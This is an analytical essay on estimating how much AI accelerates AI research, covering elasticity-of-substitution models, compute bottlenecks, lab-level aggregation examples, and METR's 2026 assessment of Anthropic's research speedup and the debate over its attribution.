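Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, are much more cautious about what one improved input can do. They treat tasks as weak links, which means that σ is below 1 and the scarcest task limits the whole. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of costs, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

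Software is about 2% of the US economy. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, making software infinitely productive would raise total output by about 2%. With their preferred σ of 0.3, doing the same for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth.

This formula leaves out what happens to the people whose work AI takes over. With σ = 0.3, it gives a gain of 1.24 for a laboratory where coding was 40% of the work and became instant. If the staff moved their spare hours to other research and did it equally well, the gain would be 1.24 ÷ 0.6, or 2.1. A laboratory probably wouldn't leave those staff idle, but it couldn't redeploy all of them that smoothly. The value of 0.3 also describes the whole economy and may not apply to research, where Kwa's calculation suggests at least 0.5.

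The idea of weak links has some historical support. Charles Jones points out that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but aren't 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide which hypothesis to test. He also observes, in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), that many earlier inventions automated parts of research, yet average US income kept growing at about 2% a year. Growth might have slowed without those inventions, so the steady rate doesn't show that they contributed little.

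Past automation also gives a reason to track which tasks AI takes over, as well as how fast it does them. Jones and Tonetti estimate that US businesses would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if they had automated no more tasks after 1950, even with machines improving as they did. The estimate is rough, because ChatGPT's research tool supplied the dates at which tasks became automated, and another plausible value of σ lowers the figure to 57%.

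*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) shows that the gain from AI in research depends on the share of tasks AI can do, how well it does them and how severe the bottlenecks are. In Jones's model, a small improvement in research machines speeds up progress in proportion to their share of the budget. If machines take 30% of spending and become 10% more productive, progress is about 3% faster. Task durations help estimate the share of tasks AI can do, but they contain almost no information about the bottlenecks.

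### Whether compute limits the gain

Mara's ticket needed eight hours of people's time and a 20-hour test run. If AI did all the human work instantly, the 28 hours would fall to 20, a speedup of 1.4. The laboratory could also run more tests at the same time if it had enough machines.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and models progress in algorithms as depending on compute for experiments, with no separate role for labour. In that model, making researchers ten times as productive would not speed up progress. The paper calls this assumption plausible, but adopts it partly because it simplifies the mathematics. Labour must matter to some extent, because researchers decide which experiments are worth running.

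Redwood Research's formula from the start, (labour speed)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45, takes a middle position. Kwa uses it to calculate that doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of about 3.5 if compute stayed the same. But the formula has σ = 1, so enough labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. Keeping the same weights and lowering σ to 0.5 gives these results:

| Uplift | Research speed, σ = 1 | Research speed, σ = 0.5 |
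|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| No limit | No limit | 2.2 |

The choice makes little difference for an uplift like Kwa's central estimate. It matters much more to people who expect AI to replace researchers altogether, because with σ = 0.5 even unlimited labour would raise the pace to only slightly more than double.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that labour can replace compute more easily in AI research than economists' estimates for other industries suggest. The forum version includes a historical argument. Since the image-recognition model AlexNet appeared in 2012, compute for experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude, and research labour by only three or four. If the two were strict complements, compute must have been the scarce input in AlexNet's time, barring a remarkable coincidence.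 Compute has since grown at least ten thousand times more than labour, so one would expect labour to be the scarce input by now.

But a useful experiment also needs far more compute than it did in 2012. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a few innovations that help more at larger scales. Researchers who tested only small models could miss such an innovation. People discussing *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* disagree about how common this is. One view is that, past some point, an experiment a tenth of the size teaches researchers only a tenth as much. Another is that experiments can be much smaller than the leading models and still large enough for their lessons to carry over.

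A laboratory's machine logs might help show whether compute is limiting its research. If the queue for its computers grows from an hour to two days after coding agents arrive, compute is probably holding back the extra experiments. If the machines sit idle while researchers decide what to run, more compute won't help much. Chan and colleagues accept that compute and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could reduce the gains, but still find at least some acceleration plausible.

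### Why individual gains don't average out

Suppose six engineers, four researchers and a computer cluster together produce experiments. Each experiment has to go through all three stages.

| Stage | Experiments per week before AI | Speedup from AI | Experiments per week with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers write the code | 12 | 4 | 48 |
| Researchers design and interpret | 15 | 1.25 | 19 |
| The cluster runs the experiments | 18 | 1 | 18 |

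Before AI, the engineers limited the laboratory to 12 experiments a week. With AI, the cluster limits it to 18, so the laboratory runs experiments 1.5 times as fast. Even if everyone answered a survey accurately, it would show an average individual uplift of 2.9, or 2.5 using the geometric mean. If the engineers became 40 times as fast instead of 4, the arithmetic mean would rise to 24.5, but the laboratory would still complete 18 experiments a week.

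A speedup for one person can also create work for someone else. When engineers produce four times as much code, someone has to review it, and the engineers' estimates of their own speed don't include the reviewer's time. This may be one reason Chen and Stratton found more pull requests after firms adopted agents but no clear rise in resolved tickets.

The laboratory could speed up further by changing its staffing and equipment. If it enlarged the cluster to handle 30 experiments a week and retrained two engineers as researchers, the four remaining engineers could code 32 a week and the six researchers could handle 28. The laboratory would then go 2.3 times as fast as before AI, even if AI helped each engineer and researcher no more than it does now. But retraining people and installing machines takes months. Until then, the engineers' time sheets would show a fourfold gain while the laboratory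 went 1.5 times as fast.

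## Whether findings from software carry over to machine-learning research

That calculation counted every experiment as equally useful. This assumption is reasonable for much software work, where most tickets end in a working fix. In research, many ideas fail, a few can account for most of the progress, and it may take months to learn which ones did.

### Half an hour that outweighs a quarter's work

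Suppose Mara's laboratory has 20 ideas for improving its training recipe. Two of them would work, each takes 40 hours to test, and there is time this quarter to test ten. If the laboratory picks ten at random, it will find one good idea on average. If Mara can rank the list well enough that each good idea has an 80% chance of making the top ten, it will find 1.6 on average. The ranking takes her half an hour, about 0.1% of the time spent on the tests, but increases the average number of good ideas found by 60%. Faster coding would produce the same gain only if it let the laboratory test 16 randomly chosen ideas instead of ten.

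Weighting the automatable share by hours would give the ranking almost no weight. A task list like Epoch AI's would at least include the ranking as a separate item, but the laboratory would still have to decide how much weight to give it. METR's survey of technical workers defined value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". That is harder to judge for research, because Mara and her manager may still not know, when a test ends, whether the idea will help a large model.

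Another problem is that merged code leaves out the time spent on failed ideas. If the laboratory spent 800 hours testing all 20 ideas but merged code only for the two that worked, a study of its merged pull requests would cover 80 hours of work, a tenth of the total. If AI then halved the time it takes to test a bad idea, the laboratory would save 360 hours, but its merged code would look the same.

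Slow feedback makes research harder for AI to learn as well as harder to record. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for attempts that succeed. It works less well when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction (Newsroom America, drawing on *MIT Technology Review*). Work records are therefore most complete for the kind of work AI does best, and a forecast based on them will probably be too optimistic about other work.

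But AI could also make good choices less important. If tests took so little time and money that the laboratory could run all 20, it would find both good ideas whatever order it tried them in. Something like this may be happening at Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher there told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more. This helps with small experiments, but trying 20 recipes on a full-sized model would be too expensive, so somebody still has to choose which ones to test at that scale.

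### Tasks without an automatic score

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks, where a program can measure the result. The models did much worse on tasks that need judgment. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance.

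Designing an evaluation involves deciding what is worth measuring, and scoring an argument is a little like reviewing a colleague's proposal. Both tasks resemble Mara's ranking more than her bug fix.

The first result is hard to reconcile with a forecast based on task length alone. The longest time horizon METR measured on its checkable tasks was 27 hours. If designing an evaluation takes a skilled person that long and the same horizon applied here, about half the designs should have been useful, and the chance of ten independent attempts all failing would be about one in a thousand. The attempts were probably not independent, since one mistaken assumption about what makes a good evaluation could spoil all of a model's designs, but having no useful designs is still far below the expected half.

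However, METR's staff design evaluations for a living, so many people outside METR might also fail to produce one that the staff found useful. Scoring philosophical arguments is also fairly different from machine-learning research. And models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so these results may not last. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, wasn't surprised by the results. He welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed.

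A laboratory could run a fairer version with its own records. It could give the questions behind some old research proposals to both an AI and a new employee, have each write proposals, and ask senior staff to rate them without knowing who wrote which. The ratings would still be opinions about untested ideas, but the staff would judge the AI and the employee by the same standard.

### Where scientists use AI

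Usage logs show more broadly which research tasks people bring to AI. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) classified 207,049 research sessions with Claude and its coding agent, Claude Code, from August and September 2026. It also surveyed 528 researchers.

Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of the Claude sessions and 48.1% of the Claude Code sessions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers spent an estimated 27.6% of their time on it. Its share of Claude sessions was therefore 1.2 times its share of working time, and its share of Claude Code sessions was 1.7 times. Writing made up another 32% of Claude sessions. Researchers used Claude much less for generating ideas and gathering data, which they had ranked as most important for their results.

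In the study, a language model also rated how well AI could in theory do each task. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that for the highest-rated fifth of tasks, the share of Claude use was two to four times the share of research time. Researchers hardly used Claude for the lowest-rated fifth, which includes most physical tasks. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) sums up the pattern as scientists using AI most where it already performs well, and not on the problems they call hardest.

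A laboratory that treated its AI logs as a sample of its research would therefore overestimate how much data analysis it does. It also couldn't use session counts to measure hours, because a five-minute question and an afternoon of coding each count as one session.

OpenAI's researchers also found AI use concentrated in a few tasks, but the tasks were different. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. The scientists often asked the AI what to investigate when exploring new directions, but when working on a specific research question, they usually supplied the question themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it.

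AI already has some influence on choices that take minutes to make but determine months of work. This influence appears in chat logs but not in tickets, and the logs don't show whether the AI's suggestions were good. Scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed greater expertise.

Anthropic's study then used an economic model to estimate how much more research each field could produce. In statistics and computer science, AI with current abilities would roughly double output, and fully automating every non-physical stage would raise it by up to 15 or 16 times. The study presents these as scenarios that depend on their assumptions, not as forecasts.

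Physical work limits how much automation can raise output, because people still have to do that work at the old pace. Under Amdahl's law, a 15-fold gain means that people still do only about 7% of the original work. In a field where 40% of the work was physical, the same automation would raise output only 2.5-fold. Machine-learning research involves little physical work, but a laboratory that produced 15 times as many results would need far more compute, unless its experiments each needed less compute or were better chosen.

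Measured gains have been much smaller than the first scenario's doubling, at least for people new to the tools. In Anthropic's trial with social scientists, those given Claude Code started 14% more projects but did not submit more papers. They were also more likely to use AI for robustness checks (39% against 28% of the control group), which test whether a finding survives different assumptions. These extra checks may improve papers without increasing their number.

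### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Research hours vary in value, so another approach is to ignore them and measure how fast the laboratory's models are improving. METR did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed Anthropic employees and had internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models themselves.

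METR found that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled compared with a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the team agreed with this estimate, and they said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed give a wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

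METR dated each model by when most employees could use it, which put unreleased and public models on one timeline. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by a return to the old rate of progress. The internal models released to staff since then make a lasting change in that rate look more likely.

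METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes every developer's models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the combined trend is a poor guide to Anthropic. A slow period before October 2025 could also have exaggerated the change. Such data can't give a precise estimate of any acceleration, but some acceleration looks much more likely than none.

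### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR could not compare Anthropic with a version of the company that didn't use AI, so it worked partly by ruling out other explanations. It ruled out faster growth in training compute, but judged that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. Its estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup applies to October 2026. If progress is twice as fast as before, this means it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI.

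The 80% is a subjective estimate. One researcher told METR that AI had let people try many more ideas, but another named hiring as probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus. In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's assessment because Anthropic redacted evidence from it, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

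Neither Anthropic nor METR is entirely disinterested. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors might welcome news of faster progress, although it could also bring stricter regulation. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models and acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

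Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

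### The dispute over compute

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the omission matters. If AI doubles the number of ideas researchers can code, a sensible company will also want twice as much compute to test them.

With Redwood Research's exponents, labour then accounts for 55% of the resulting speedup and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to compute, and leaves 20% unexplained. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, supports the argument by quoting an Anthropic researcher who reports being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

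The split assumes that Anthropic can keep buying compute at the same price. If extra compute becomes more expensive as the company uses more, it will buy less, and AI's share of the credit will be larger. Tadepalli calculates that this share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute use.

Part of the disagreement is about which counterfactual to use. If Anthropic added the compute only because AI gave researchers more to test, METR can fairly attribute the whole 80% to AI. If the question is how much acceleration would remain if experiment compute were frozen, 44% is the more relevant figure. Tadepalli is asking the second question, since the post argues for regulation that restricts such compute.

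Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a very different view of researchers' uplift by assuming that compute did not grow faster. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment. Since larger training runs account for part of AI progress, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour would have to increase by the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Improvements also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that the uplift needed by now is about 10 times.

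That is close to the 12 from the Slack polls, and Cotra remarks on how closely the two figures match. But the match depends on experiment compute having followed its previous trend. If compute grew with uplift, as Tadepalli expects, researchers would need much less help from AI to produce the same result.

### Which estimates fit the measured progress

The compute question also affects how well METR's result supports the estimates from work records. Redwood Research's guess that a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs gives

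overall pace = 1/3 + 2/3 × U^0.55

if experiment compute doesn't change, where U is researchers' uplift. If experiment compute rises by the same factor as uplift, U^0.55 becomes U.

| Estimate for Anthropic | Uplift | Overall pace, compute unchanged | Overall pace, compute rises with uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush, from merged code | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Kwa, from merged code | 2.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
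| March poll of research staff | 4 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Merged code at face value | 8 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| October Slack polls | 12 | 2.9 | 8.3 |

METR's estimate is about 2, with 1.3 to 3 plausible. If compute didn't change, every row but Rush's falls within that range, so the result barely tests the estimates. If compute rose with uplift, METR's result rules out the two largest figures and matches Kwa's almost exactly. That match is partly luck, because METR's figure is an average over a year in which the tools changed several times, and the formula omits the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

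The test is still useful because it shows that a heavily corrected count of code can give a believable answer, and that the correction can go too far. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, about what the formula gives for Redwood Research's April guess of a 1.55 uplift.

METR's result also fits the recent acceleration in time horizons. But both measures use tasks with clear answers, so their agreement is weak evidence of how well AI can choose ideas or design evaluations. Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's automation index, which was 26% in August, and expects Claude to be leading most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027. METR's figure can't confirm that forecast because it doesn't measure who led the work.

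### The same speedup from different causes

Suppose three laboratories have each doubled their pace of research. At Northside, AI does half the work alone and people do the other half as before. At Eastgate, AI completes no tasks alone but halves the time people need for each one. Westfield uses no AI and has hired more researchers. The share of work automated is 50% at Northside and zero at the other two, but a measurement of total progress would show the same twofold speedup at all three.

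Anthropic probably resembles Eastgate more than Northside in the parts of model training that matter most. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions there on its own, although researchers described early signs that it might soon be able to. METR (2026) had already objected, in its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, that the company overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

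METR published no breakdown of the speedup by stage of training, so outsiders can't tell whether it came from data preparation, faster experiments or better ideas. Records of hours by activity can help. If Eastgate had kept them before and after it adopted AI, it could see whether coding took less time while choosing ideas took just as long.

Records for individual people can also separate the effect of AI from the effect of hiring. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same Anthropic employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Hiring can't directly explain a rise in one person's output, but people may have adopted the tools just as they became more experienced or moved to work that suited AI.
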